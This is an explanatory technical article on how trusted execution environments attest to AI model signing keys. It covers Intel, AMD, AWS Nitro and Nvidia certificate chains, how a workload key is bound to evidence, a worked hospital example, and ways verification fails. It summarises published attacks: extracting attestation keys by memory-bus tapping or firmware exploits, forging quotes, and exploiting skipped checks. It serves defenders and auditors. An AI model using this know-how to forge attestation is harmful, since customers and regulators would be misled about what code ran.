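# Hardware attestation of model signing keys in trusted execution environments

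## Signing keys, protected hardware and attestation

Hardware attestation of a model signing key shows a remote party which program holds the private key used to make a digital signature, and what kind of machine the program runs on. An AI company loads the program into a protected part of the processor, which the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The program generates a key pair there, and the processor signs a statement that identifies the program and includes a hash of the public key. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer and believes that the private key has never left that part of the processor can treat later signatures from that key as made by that program.

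### What a signature shows

A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes a hash H(*m*), a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the message changes, and combines it with the private key to get a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). The recipient runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*) with the claimed signer's public key and the same hash function, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* requires. If the check passes, the recipient has assurance that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page.

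Strictly, the first assurance is only that whoever made *s* could use *sk*. A private key is a number, so a copy on a stolen laptop makes signatures just as valid as those made with the original in a vault. Certificate authorities, which issue certificates tying public keys to names, routinely face this limit. *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes authorities that ask an applicant to demonstrate separately that the private key is in secure hardware, because the applicant's signature cannot show this.

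AI developers use signing keys in two different ways. In one, a publisher signs a model's weights file, which contains its learned numbers, once per release and can keep the key offline between releases. The downloader worries that a third party could swap the file in transit. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format for signing models this way.

A running service signs outputs or test results to state that an answer came from model M, or that a model got a particular score on a test. The signing key must be available on a server at all times, and the operator who controls it often has the most to gain from a false statement. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a plain signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". In the scheme in *AEX* (2026), which works at a model's programming interface (API), a signature establishes which issuer vouched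 for a given pair of request and output. Proving what code or model actually ran is a stronger claim, and *AEX* leaves that to other methods, including attestation.

Attestation therefore matters most for the running service, but it also has some bearing on weights files. Bursell's talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* describes training a model inside protected hardware and embedding the resulting certificate in the finished system, so that a user can trace the system back to its training program and data.

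### What protected hardware isolates

On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read every program's memory, so an administrator can copy a signing key out of it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a set of processor features meant to prevent this. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of chip vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, defines a TEE as giving "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the running code. Outsiders include the host's operating system and hypervisor, its administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

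The main obstacle is that a server's memory chips sit outside the processor, where others can access them. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the usual solution. The processor reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the protected workload, computes on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before writing it back. No software on the machine can read the key, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it can read the workload's data only in encrypted form. It can also observe which addresses the workload accesses and when, a leak noted in Gloria Z's primer, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026).

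An enclave is a single protected program or virtual machine, and chip vendors offer two designs. Intel's SGX protects a single process. The developer splits an application in two, keeping the sensitive part in encrypted memory and leaving the other part to deal with the operating system. This leaves little code to review, but the developer must restructure the software, heavy input and output runs slowly, and specialised hardware such as GPUs is not supported. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, called a "confidential VM", which runs existing applications without source code changes. ANSSI expects most future development to be in confidential VMs.

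Large models need GPUs, which is a strong reason to run AI workloads in confidential VMs. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system for supervised testing of AI agents that runs the agent's control logic in a TDX virtual machine and the model on an Nvidia H100 GPU, which has its own TEE. A confidential VM has a larger trusted computing base (TCB) than a process enclave, meaning that more hardware, firmware and software must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes a whole operating system and, according to ANSSI, often the cloud provider's boot firmware, which the customer may have no way to inspect. To compromise a signing key in a small process enclave, an attacker has to find a flaw in the small amount of code around the key, whereas in a confidential VM a flaw in the guest's kernel may be enough.

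### Measurement

Isolation alone gives a remote party no evidence that a program is running inside a TEE. Bursell gives the example of a colleague he does not trust, whom he therefore asks to run his program inside a TEE. The colleague's assurance that he has done so does not help, because Bursell does not trust his word.

The remedy starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. In a confidential VM the untrusted host copies the program image into memory and hands it over, and the TEE hashes what it has received. The host remains free to load a doctored program, but the hash will then differ from the expected one. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the resulting attestation as a formula:

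σ = Sign(*sk*_TEE, (Hash(Code), challenge))

Here *sk*_TEE is the platform's attestation key, which the hardware protects. The challenge is a fresh random value from the verifier, and including it in σ prevents an old statement from being replayed. The signed statement is the evidence.

The platform uses the attestation key to sign statements about what an enclave is running, while the program inside the enclave uses the workload signing key to sign model outputs or test results. The report data field in the attestation evidence connects the two keys. The enclave fills in this field itself, usually with a hash of its workload public key.

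A measurement has two limits. First, it covers only what the host loaded at launch. ANSSI warns that an enclave can later add memory pages that do not appear in the evidence, so the measured first stage has to check whatever it loads next, including model weights. Second, a hash identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A match means known-good code only if somebody has audited the source and can rebuild the same binary from it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) likewise treats a software hash as meaningful only when it is linked to something like an audit. A customer who has a hash but no source code can tell little more than that two machines started from the same image.

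### The roles in remote attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a common vocabulary in RFC 9334, an informational document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Suppose a hospital pays for access to a medical model and wants to know that the answers come from the version an independent laboratory tested. The roles might then fall out like this:

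| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server running the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and its ability to sign evidence | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The testing laboratory |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a stated policy | A firm that specialises in such checks |
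| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The hospital |

The Confidential Computing Consortium describes a typical attestation exchange. The verifier opens a secure channel and sends a challenge. The attester passes the challenge to its trusted hardware, which gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the reference values and confirms that the reply contains its challenge. To check the signature, the verifier relies on a chain of certificates from the chip vendor, which acts as the endorser.

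One organisation can hold several roles, and Birkholz and colleagues place no limit on the combinations. In practice, it matters who holds which roles, because if the company that runs the server also supplies the reference values and acts as verifier, the hospital is again relying on the company's word.

Birkholz and colleagues also caution that an attester's state may change right after it produces evidence. This matters especially for signed outputs, because the enclave may keep signing for weeks after the verifier's check. The hospital is relying on the key never having left the enclave described in the evidence, and on that enclave still behaving as its measured code should.

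### Why a key vault is not enough

Organisations already guard keys with hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM is a separate appliance that stores a private key and signs whatever an authorised caller submits. An intruder cannot extract the key, but one who takes over an authorised caller can have the module sign anything, because the module receives a hash and a valid credential and cannot check which program computed the hash.

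A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers, has a similar gap. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a typical TPM protects keys and signs with them but cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives is correct. It also cannot run arbitrary code. A TPM can attest to the software on a machine, but Birkholz and colleagues explain that it relies on another component to supply the measurements, so the resulting statement is only as reliable as that component. In a TEE, the hardware measures the program, and the program that computes the output also holds the key that signs that output.

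TEEs are weaker than many HSMs against physical attack. Birkholz and colleagues class a TEE as a measure for a "moderately protected" system. For a highly protected one, they look to specialised hardware that resists people opening the chip, glitching its power supply or reading its secrets from its power use. Many HSMs are hardware of that kind. The Consortium's table comparing TEEs with TPMs shows TEEs as having nearly every property listed, but it doesn't specify an attacker, so it is a poor guide to how well TEEs withstand physical attack. An obvious way to combine TEEs and HSMs would be an HSM that checks an enclave's evidence before signing, but ANSSI found no such product available in October 2025.

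### Two attackers

The standard attacker in this field, typically a rogue cloud administrator, controls all the software outside the enclave, including the host's operating system, hypervisor and BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). This attacker can alter a program before launch, stop it, restart it and feed it hostile input.

A stronger attacker also has physical access to the machine. According to ANSSI, this attacker can read and write physical memory at will, tamper with the wiring between components and, at the most capable, extract secrets from the TEE itself. The sources disagree about how much of this a TEE should withstand. The Consortium includes some physical attacks in its scope, such as monitoring the memory bus and pulling data from memory chips, and excludes only long or invasive work such as chip scraping. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks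 from their security target altogether, which leaves out the memory bus attacks that the Consortium includes. Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from *KNOX*.

Even for software attacks alone, ANSSI judges confidential computing not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Confidential computing is designed to stop this kind of attacker, but ANSSI recommends it as an added layer of defence. The manufacturer is also a potential threat because, as Gloria Z notes, anyone who can certify attestation keys can in principle produce valid evidence for any measurement without owning a chip.

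The relevant attacker depends on who is under suspicion. In ordinary cloud computing, a customer hides data from a cloud provider that has a reputation to protect. With signed model outputs, the suspect is often the AI company running the server, perhaps in its own building. The company then controls the locked cages and cameras that normally deter physical attacks. As one response, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can accept only particular devices in places it considers secure, rather than every genuine chip from a vendor. That works for an auditor who controls a room in the data centre, but not for an ordinary API customer, who has no such room.

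### Who wants attested signatures

Customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, includes deployers who lie about which model is running, or who subvert attestation, among the adversaries that oversight of deployed models must address. Checking which model is running is hard without trusted hardware. Customers of closed models can't re-run a query to compare answers because they don't have the weights. According to Gloria Z, zero-knowledge proofs, which establish by mathematics alone that a computation took place, slow inference by several orders of magnitude. *FlashProve-Next* still rejects hardware attestation because it moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware and ties the method to particular GPUs, excluding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

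Attestation appeals to regulators because it provides evidence that several of them can check separately. Article 57 of the EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings for testing AI systems before they reach the market. It requires the authority in charge to give written proof of what took place there and calls for cooperation between national authorities. Duddu and colleagues read this as a need for tamper-resistant records that each authority can verify without trusting the developer or the other authorities. In their prototype, attestation added less than one per cent overhead.

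Auditors could request evidence directly from a company's servers and confirm which code handles user data without seeing the data. Gloria Z extends the idea to declarations of work, in which a server records that it used a certain model to produce certain outputs from certain inputs, with all three hashed. She sees a large gap in this approach, because an enclave's accurate report gives no evidence about undeclared work in a second virtual machine on the same host. She roughly estimates that one per cent of a 10,000-GPU data centre could reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

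States checking an agreement on AI are the most demanding users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says confidential computing "may be highly applicable" to the task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) regards secure outside testing of models, for which TEEs are one option, as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between governments. A government has physical access to its own data centres and may have leverage over a chip vendor, and in *Beyond Training* Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a deployer with those advantages. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues for a more modest standard borrowed from nuclear inspection, under which hardware must reveal tampering but need not prevent it. The drawback for a signing key is that a broken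 seal casts doubt on every signature made since the last inspection that found the seal intact.

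## How chip vendors create and certify attestation keys

A verifier accepts evidence because a chain of signatures connects it to a key that the verifier already trusts. On Intel and AMD processors, the chain starts from a secret number stored in the chip's fuses, which are tiny on-chip links set at the factory. The chip has to derive a signing key from that secret without exposing it to any software that the machine's operator controls, and the vendor has to certify the matching public key while the chip is in someone else's data centre. An attacker who uses a flaw in old firmware to steal a key should also not be able to pose as a patched machine. Both vendors therefore derive keys partly from the TCB version, the security version numbers of the platform's firmware and microcode, so that a security update changes the key.

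### Intel: from fuses to quote

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes two secrets in every SGX processor, a Provisioning Root Key and a Sealing Root Key. Software cannot read either one. When an enclave executes the EGETKEY instruction, the processor computes a key from the hardware secret, the TCB version and the identity of the calling enclave. Another publisher's enclave that makes the same request gets a different key.

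Two small enclaves, both written and signed by Intel, build the attestation chain on top of this. The Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE) derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is the key that Intel certifies. The Quoting Enclave holds the attestation key, which signs evidence about other enclaves. Intel (2025), in the reference for its quoting library, sets out how they work together:

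1. The Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key pair. It asks the processor for a report on itself and puts a hash of the new public key in the report data field.
2. The PCE checks this report and signs it with the PCK. The signed report serves as a certificate for the attestation key.
3. An application enclave, such as one holding a workload signing key, asks the processor for a report on itself. The report contains the enclave's measurement, its report data and a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute or check. Enclaves on the same machine can obtain that key, but a remote verifier cannot.
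4. The Quoting Enclave checks the MAC and signs the report with the attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote.

According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in cloud confidential VMs, the quote also carries Intel's certificate for the PCK and the PCK's signature over the attestation key, so the verifier receives the machine's part of the chain with the quote. The verifier must still confirm that the report in step 2 describes Intel's Quoting Enclave, because a rogue enclave in its place could sign anything. Intel's verification library has a separate error code for this mismatch.

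The Quoting Enclave does not need to store its private key, because it can compute the same key again after a restart. It starts from its sealing key K, which EGETKEY supplies, and computes three 128-bit blocks with AES-CMAC, a keyed function built on the AES cipher:

Bᵢ = AES-CMAC(K, i ‖ label), for i = 1, 2, 3

The enclave joins B₁, B₂ and B₃ end to end, keeps the first 320 bits, and feeds them to a standard NIST procedure that produces a 256-bit ECDSA private key. K depends on the current security versions, so an update to the processor's microcode, the PCE or the Quoting Enclave gives the machine a new attestation key, which the PCE must then certify.

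### Intel's certificates and its copy of the secret

Intel's (2020) profile for Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificates specifies a self-signed root, valid to the end of 2049, that certifies two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor machines and one for multiprocessor machines. The intermediates issue PCK certificates, which last about seven years. Each PCK certificate lists the security versions of sixteen platform components and of the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), so it certifies the key for one machine at one patch level. A separate signing certificate under the same root authenticates Intel's data on trusted computing base (TCB) versions, which verifiers use to check whether that patch level is current. Cloud providers can download PCK certificates in bulk, so their servers don't need to contact Intel while running.

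Intel keeps a copy of each processor's Provisioning Root Key, so it can certify the chip's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) without receiving it from the chip. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel repeats the chip's derivation and issues a certificate for the result. Intel can therefore compute the private half of the PCK as well. With that, Intel or a thief who copied the stored root keys could certify a new attestation key and sign quotes for enclaves that do not exist. The chip derives its own attestation key from a separate sealing secret, but this does not prevent the forgery because the forger does not need that key.

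On a server with two or more processors, an enclave must get the same key whichever processor it runs on, but Intel did not want any processor's hardware secret to leave its package. The processors therefore set up encrypted sessions with one another and generate new, random root keys for the whole platform. Each processor encrypts its copy of the root keys under its own hardware keys and saves it in persistent storage, such as flash memory.

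Intel does not have these platform keys until the server registers, so it cannot certify anything derived from them before then. To register, the server sends a manifest that lists its processors and includes its platform provisioning root key. The registration service authenticates the processors, checks the configuration and computes the PCKs. Intel's documentation for that service describes storing the platform keys for later use. The documentation for its certification service describes an alternative in which Intel discards the keys as soon as it has derived the PCK and sets the CachedKeys flag to "false" in the certificate. A verifier concerned about a later theft from Intel can check that flag, but it still has to trust that Intel deleted the keys.

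### Why SGX and TDX share a root

Intel's confidential VMs use the same chain. The TDX module, Intel's software layer between the hypervisor and the protected VMs, produces a report with the VM's measurements, the platform's security version, 64 bytes of report data and a MAC. The report then goes to a TDX version of the Quoting Enclave. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that this Quoting Enclave is an SGX enclave, and that the PCE certifies the enclave's attestation key with the PCK. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the finished quote covers both the TDX platform's TCB and the software in the VM.

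TDX attestation therefore fails whenever SGX attestation fails at the PCE. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call the PCE a single source of trust for both. They extracted a PCK by tapping a server's memory bus and could then sign false SGX and TDX reports. An AI company might keep its workload signing key in a small SGX enclave and run the model in a TDX VM on the same server. This leaves less code around the key, but the two quotes don't give the verifier independent evidence, because one stolen PCK is enough to forge both.

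### AMD: a key for each firmware version

On AMD chips, the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm core with its own firmware on the same die as the main processor, produces the attestation report. In the exchange described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the confidential VM sends a request with 64 bytes of report data over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read. The secure processor then assembles the report and signs it, usually with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD has no counterpart to the Quoting Enclave, so the key that AMD certifies for the chip signs the VM's evidence directly.

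Before SEV-SNP, AMD's chips signed attestation reports with a key that never changed. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could reinstall old firmware, break into it, copy the key and then forge reports for any firmware version, including patched ones. The VCEK avoids this with a hash chain.

Take the bootloader, the first piece of updatable firmware, whose version number runs from 0 to 255. Call the chip's root seed T₂₅₅. The boot ROM, code that AMD cannot change after manufacture, hashes downwards from it:

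Tᵢ₋₁ = H(Tᵢ)

The value for version *v* is thus the seed hashed 255 − *v* times. Around version 6 the chain looks like this:

| Bootloader version | Chain value | Hashes from the root seed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | T₇ | 248 |
| 6 | T₆ = H(T₇) | 249 |
| 5 | T₅ = H(T₆) | 250 |
| 4 | T₄ = H(T₅) | 251 |

On a machine running version 6, the boot ROM computes T₆, erases every value above it and locks the root seed. It then passes the bootloader S₆ = H(00000000 ‖ T₆), which goes into the current key, and T₅, which lets the firmware recreate older keys, since hashing T₅ gives T₄, hashing T₄ gives T₃, and so on. The zeros keep S₆ out of this chain, because without them it would be H(T₆), which is T₅.

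If an attacker exploits a vulnerability in version 6 to copy both numbers, AMD can release version 7, whose key depends on S₇ = H(00000000 ‖ T₇). To get T₇, the attacker would need to find an input that hashes to T₆, which is infeasible if the hash function is secure. The attacker can still forge reports for version 6 and below, but a verifier that requires version 7 will reject them.

The bootloader then treats S₆ as the top of a new chain and hashes down to the version of the next layer. That layer does the same for the one after it, so the final key depends on the versions of all the layers. Shen and Qin describe three updatable layers on the first SEV-SNP chips, code-named Milan: bootloader, SEV firmware and processor microcode. AMD's firmware specification also lists the secure processor's operating system in the TCB version for those chips, and adds a fifth component for the newer Turin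 generation.

AMD's specification says that the VCEK can be computed for any TCB version up to the current one. An attacker who controls the firmware can do this because they have the chain values. Asad and colleagues say that a stolen VCEK for one version does not help an attacker work out the key for another, but this is true only if the attacker has just the finished VCEK.

AMD permits this downward computation so that data encrypted under an old version's key remains readable after an update. It also lets a hypervisor install new firmware and have reports signed with the older key until customers have fetched certificates for the new one. The hypervisor can also install firmware provisionally, for example from version 1.51.1 to 1.51.21, and roll back if something breaks. During the trial, the signing key is derived from a version no newer than the last one the operator committed to. The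 operator can therefore make a machine's firmware appear older than it is, but not newer, provided the firmware works correctly.

All of this depends on the root seed staying secret, and Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan chips using software alone.

### AMD's certificates and the cloud provider's key

The AMD Root Key (ARK) certifies the AMD SEV Key (ASK), which certifies each chip's VCEK. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), each processor generation has its own ARK and ASK, with a few exceptions such as Siena, which shares Genoa's. The VCEK certificate identifies the chip and lists its firmware versions.

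A verifier gets the certificate by sending the chip's identifier and version numbers to AMD's key distribution service, which creates the certificate on request and does not store it. Customers can also request certificates for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released, to have them ready when the update arrives. AMD could hardly do this unless it could compute any chip's VCEK at any version. Like Intel, it must therefore hold secrets sufficient to forge evidence for chips in other people's machines.

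Some cloud providers dislike the VCEK because it lets customers identify individual chips. AMD offers them the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which comes from a 256-bit seed that AMD generates for each provider and processor generation. The provider asks AMD for the chain value for a given machine and TCB version, and AMD encrypts it under a key derived from that chip's secret. The provider then loads the encrypted value into the secure processor, which can sign with the VLEK instead of the VCEK. The hypervisor can also bar a VM from using the VCEK. A separate intermediate key certifies the VLEK, and according to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the certificate names the cloud provider, not the chip.

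A provider's machines of the same generation and TCB version all share one VLEK, so an attacker who extracts it from one machine can forge reports for any of them. A verifier relying on the VLEK also cannot limit acceptance to chips in rooms that an auditor has inspected, because the signature shows only that the chip belongs to the provider's fleet. An auditor who wants to pin an AI service to known machines should insist on the VCEK, which identifies the chip. Asad and colleagues understate the difference when they regard the two keys as equivalent for a verifier except that one identifies the chip.

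### AWS Nitro: the operator as root

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a design in which the cloud operator is the root of trust. A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine split off from a customer's rented machine. It has no disk or network connection, only a local channel to the customer's machine. AWS's hypervisor and dedicated Nitro hardware, which handles storage, networking and management, isolate the enclave.

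On request, the Nitro hypervisor produces a signed attestation document. It contains hashes of the enclave's image, kernel and application, and the enclave can add a public key, a challenge and other data. The signature's certificate chain ends at a root that AWS runs. Nitro attestation doesn't use Intel's or AMD's attestation keys, even when the enclave runs on their processors.

A Nitro enclave protects a customer's secrets from the customer's own administrators and from an intruder who has taken over the rented machine. Its attestation cannot show that AWS itself is honest, because AWS designs and operates the system and signs the attestations. This limitation matters if AWS is selling the model, because the attestation then adds little to AWS's word. If an AI start-up instead rents machines from AWS and signs its model's outputs inside a Nitro enclave, the start-up has the motive to lie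 but no physical access to the server. AWS's attestation is then independent evidence, perhaps better than attestation from an Intel chip in the start-up's own building.

Nitro enclaves also have no access to GPUs, so a large model has to run on another machine. The enclave can hold the signing key and check what it receives before signing, but its attestation document does not cover that other machine.

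### Nvidia GPUs and the join to the CPU

The TEE in an Nvidia H100 has its own root of trust. During manufacture, Nvidia puts a unique private key in each GPU and certifies the matching public key. When the GPU runs in confidential mode, it measures its firmware and settings, and on request it signs the measurements together with a challenge. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia, either directly or through Nvidia's attestation service.

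The measurements do not cover the model. They identify a genuine GPU with particular firmware, and they would be the same whichever weights it had loaded. The program that loads the weights runs in a confidential VM on the CPU, so any evidence about the model has to come from there. The verifier needs both pieces of evidence, and it also needs a reason to believe that this VM is using this GPU. A careful deployment supplies one as follows:

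1. The CPU's TEE measures the confidential VM. The measured code includes, or checks before loading, the Nvidia driver and the program that examines the GPU.
2. The driver opens a session with the GPU, which proves its identity with its certified key. The two sides agree on encryption keys, so the host sees only ciphertext passing between them.
3. The VM asks the GPU for evidence, using a fresh challenge.
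4. The VM hashes the GPU's evidence together with the verifier's challenge and the workload public key. It puts the hash in the report data field and requests evidence from the CPU.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains, recomputes the hash and compares it with the report data.

A model spread over eight GPUs needs eight pieces of GPU evidence in the hash.

Step 4 links the two documents, but the hash alone does not prove that the GPU is connected to the VM. A dishonest program could hash evidence from a GPU in another building. The verifier rules this out by using the VM's measurement to confirm that the code accepts evidence only from the GPU it has opened a session with. Putting the VM's identity in the GPU's challenge would not prove the connection either, because the GPU signs any challenge it receives and cannot check where it came from.

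The link between CPU and GPU attestation is only as strong as the CPU's evidence. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this against dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. Having already broken TDX attestation, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to break anything in the GPU. They then ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation.

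A newer feature, trusted I/O, lets a confidential VM admit a device into its protected memory, and the CPU's security firmware helps check the device. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's attestation reports can show that a platform has the feature switched on. That flag alone does not identify the GPU the VM is using.

### What each design asks the verifier to trust

| Design | Key that signs the evidence | Root | What the verifier has to trust |
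|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Attestation key of the Quoting Enclave, certified by the PCK | Intel | Intel's store of root keys; the processor, PCE and Quoting Enclave; for TDX, also the TDX module |
| AMD with VCEK | A key for one chip at one TCB version | AMD | AMD's key service; the secure processor's boot ROM and firmware |
| AMD with VLEK | A key shared across one provider's machines | AMD | As for the VCEK, plus every other machine that holds the key |
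| AWS Nitro | A key that AWS certifies | AWS | AWS as designer, operator and certifier |
| Nvidia GPU | A key for one GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia's certificates and GPU firmware; the CPU's evidence for the link to the workload |

Anyone verifying an AI service that runs on a TDX machine with an H100 has to trust both Intel and Nvidia, and a failure at either one can invalidate the claim about where the model ran. Nvidia's attestation is needed because the CPU cannot attest to the GPU's firmware, but it does not protect against a failure at Intel.

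The Intel and AMD designs also require trust in whoever has physical custody of the server. Asad and colleagues point out that in a typical cloud the same company runs the hypervisor and owns the building. SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that this company may attack through the hypervisor but will not tamper with the hardware.

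## Binding a signing key to an enclave and checking the result

Chip vendors certify attestation keys but never see the workload signing keys that programs generate. The report data field links a signing key to an attestation key if the enclave fills in the field correctly and the verifier checks it.

### The protocol

(*sk*, *pk*) is the workload key pair, *ak* is the platform's private attestation key, and *c* is the verifier's challenge. The symbol ‖ concatenates two strings.

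1. The enclave generates (*sk*, *pk*) and keeps *sk* in its protected memory.
2. The verifier picks a random 32-byte challenge *c* and sends it to the enclave.
3. The enclave computes R = H(*pk* ‖ *c*) and asks the platform for evidence with R in the 64-byte report data field.
4. The platform assembles E = (M, T, F, R), where M is the measurement, T the TCB version and F a set of flags, one of which records whether debugging is on. It signs this with the attestation key: σ = Sign(*ak*, E).
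5. The enclave sends the verifier *pk*, E, σ and the certificates for the attestation key.
6. For each message *m*, the enclave computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)) and sends *m* with *s*.

The hash in step 3 saves space. A common type of public key takes up 64 bytes, which would leave no room for the challenge, and some keys are far longer. Asad and colleagues describe hashing as the standard way to commit to anything that does not fit. An enclave can also hash a manifest, a document listing further claims about the enclave, and send the manifest alongside the evidence.

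Designs differ in what they hash. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that runs AI models on users' messages inside AMD confidential VMs. Its enclaves put two hashes in the field, one of the public key and one of a bundle containing the client's challenge and proofs about the software. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes small enclaves inside a confidential VM. AMD's hardware measures only the VM, so the system hashes the inner enclave's measurement together with the public key and the challenge.

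Whatever the choice, both sides must agree on the exact order and length of the hashed items. A program that uses the field for several purposes should also add a label, so that nobody can pass off a hash made for one purpose as one made for another. Duddu and He label each of their signed statements with its type.

Enclaves also differ in when they generate keys. Those in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a design for confidential AI safety audits, generate a key pair once, at boot, while Meta's generate a new pair for every connection.

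The platform treats R as 64 arbitrary bytes, so its signature establishes that a program with measurement M supplied those bytes, but not who holds *sk*. To conclude that only this enclave can sign with *sk*, the verifier has to know what the program does.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital pays an AI company to read X-rays. The company signs each reading with a program called Medsign, which runs in a confidential VM on an AMD server. An independent laboratory has audited Medsign's source code and published the measurement to expect. The values here are fictitious, and the table gives only the ends of the long ones.

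| Name | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge *c* | 7f3a…19d2 | The hospital picks it at random |
| Public key *pk* | 04b1…8ee6 | Medsign generates it |
| Report data R | e92c…4071 | SHA-512(*pk* ‖ *c*), exactly 64 bytes |
| Measurement M | 5d08…a6b3 | The AMD Secure Processor computes it at launch |
| TCB version T | 10, 0, 24, 84 | Bootloader, secure processor's operating system, SEV firmware, microcode |
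| Debug flag | 0 | The company's launch settings |
| Message *m* | "Scan 4471: no fracture" | The model, through Medsign |
| Signature *s* | 3c77…d015 | Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)) |

The hospital then makes seven checks:

1. It follows the certificate chain from AMD's root to the chip's VCEK and uses that key to check σ over E. The root must match a copy that the hospital already holds, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake root along with everything else.
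2. It looks for the certificates on AMD's revocation list, which names those that AMD has withdrawn.
3. It confirms that the TCB version in the evidence agrees with the one in the VCEK certificate, and that every component meets the hospital's minimum, say 10, 0, 23, 84. Newer microcode does not make up for older firmware.
4. It confirms that the debug flag is 0.
5. It compares M with the laboratory's published value, 5d08…a6b3.
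6. It computes SHA-512(*pk* ‖ *c*) from the key it received and the challenge it sent, and confirms that the result is e92c…4071.
7. It runs Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*).

The first six checks establish trust in *pk*. The hospital runs them once and repeats them when it wants newer evidence. It runs the seventh check on every reading.

A careful verifier would also read other fields in AMD's evidence, which, according to Asad and colleagues, record whether the machine completed a memory check at boot, which mitigations were active, and which privilege level inside the VM requested the evidence. The third check differs slightly on Intel machines, where the verifier looks up the TCB version in data signed by Intel to get a status such as "up to date" or "out of date".

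### What an attacker gains when a check is missing

The company itself is the obvious attacker here. If the hospital doesn't check the certificate chain, the company can create its own "attestation key" on a laptop, without protected hardware, and use it to sign any values of M, T and R.

Verification software has had similar flaws in practice. NIST's *CVE-2026-22696 Detail* describes one in dcap-qvl, an open-source library that checks Intel quotes. The library downloaded the data that identifies Intel's genuine Quoting Enclave but did not check the signature on that data. An attacker could therefore substitute data naming a malicious enclave, and the library would accept any quote that enclave signed. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Intel (2026) later disclosed a high-severity flaw in its own verification library, affecting versions 1.20 to 1.24. Because both flaws were in the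 verification software, verifiers had to update their own copies, and patching the server would not have fixed the problem.

Without a revocation check, the company can use a stolen attestation key that the vendor has already withdrawn. An old revocation list can allow this too, until the verifier refreshes it. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, verification data currently expires 30 days after download, so a verifier who refreshes it only at the deadline could accept a withdrawn key for most of a month. WhatsApp's client has the revocation lists for AMD's intermediate certificates built in, so a new revocation presumably takes effect only when the user updates the app.

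It is easy to implement only part of the TCB check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's pre-launch audit of Meta's service, which found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In one, the client read the patch level from the evidence but never compared it with AMD's certificate, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could report a newer patch level. The comparison would reveal the false report, because the old firmware's VCEK does not match the new firmware's certificate. Meta fixed the client to read the patch level from the certificate.

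Developers can also leave a check switched off. The verifier code for Oasis, a blockchain platform, rejects out-of-date machines, but one setting makes it accept them and another makes it skip quote verification. Both settings, whose names begin with "unsafe", are convenient in testing but would seriously weaken the security of a released client.

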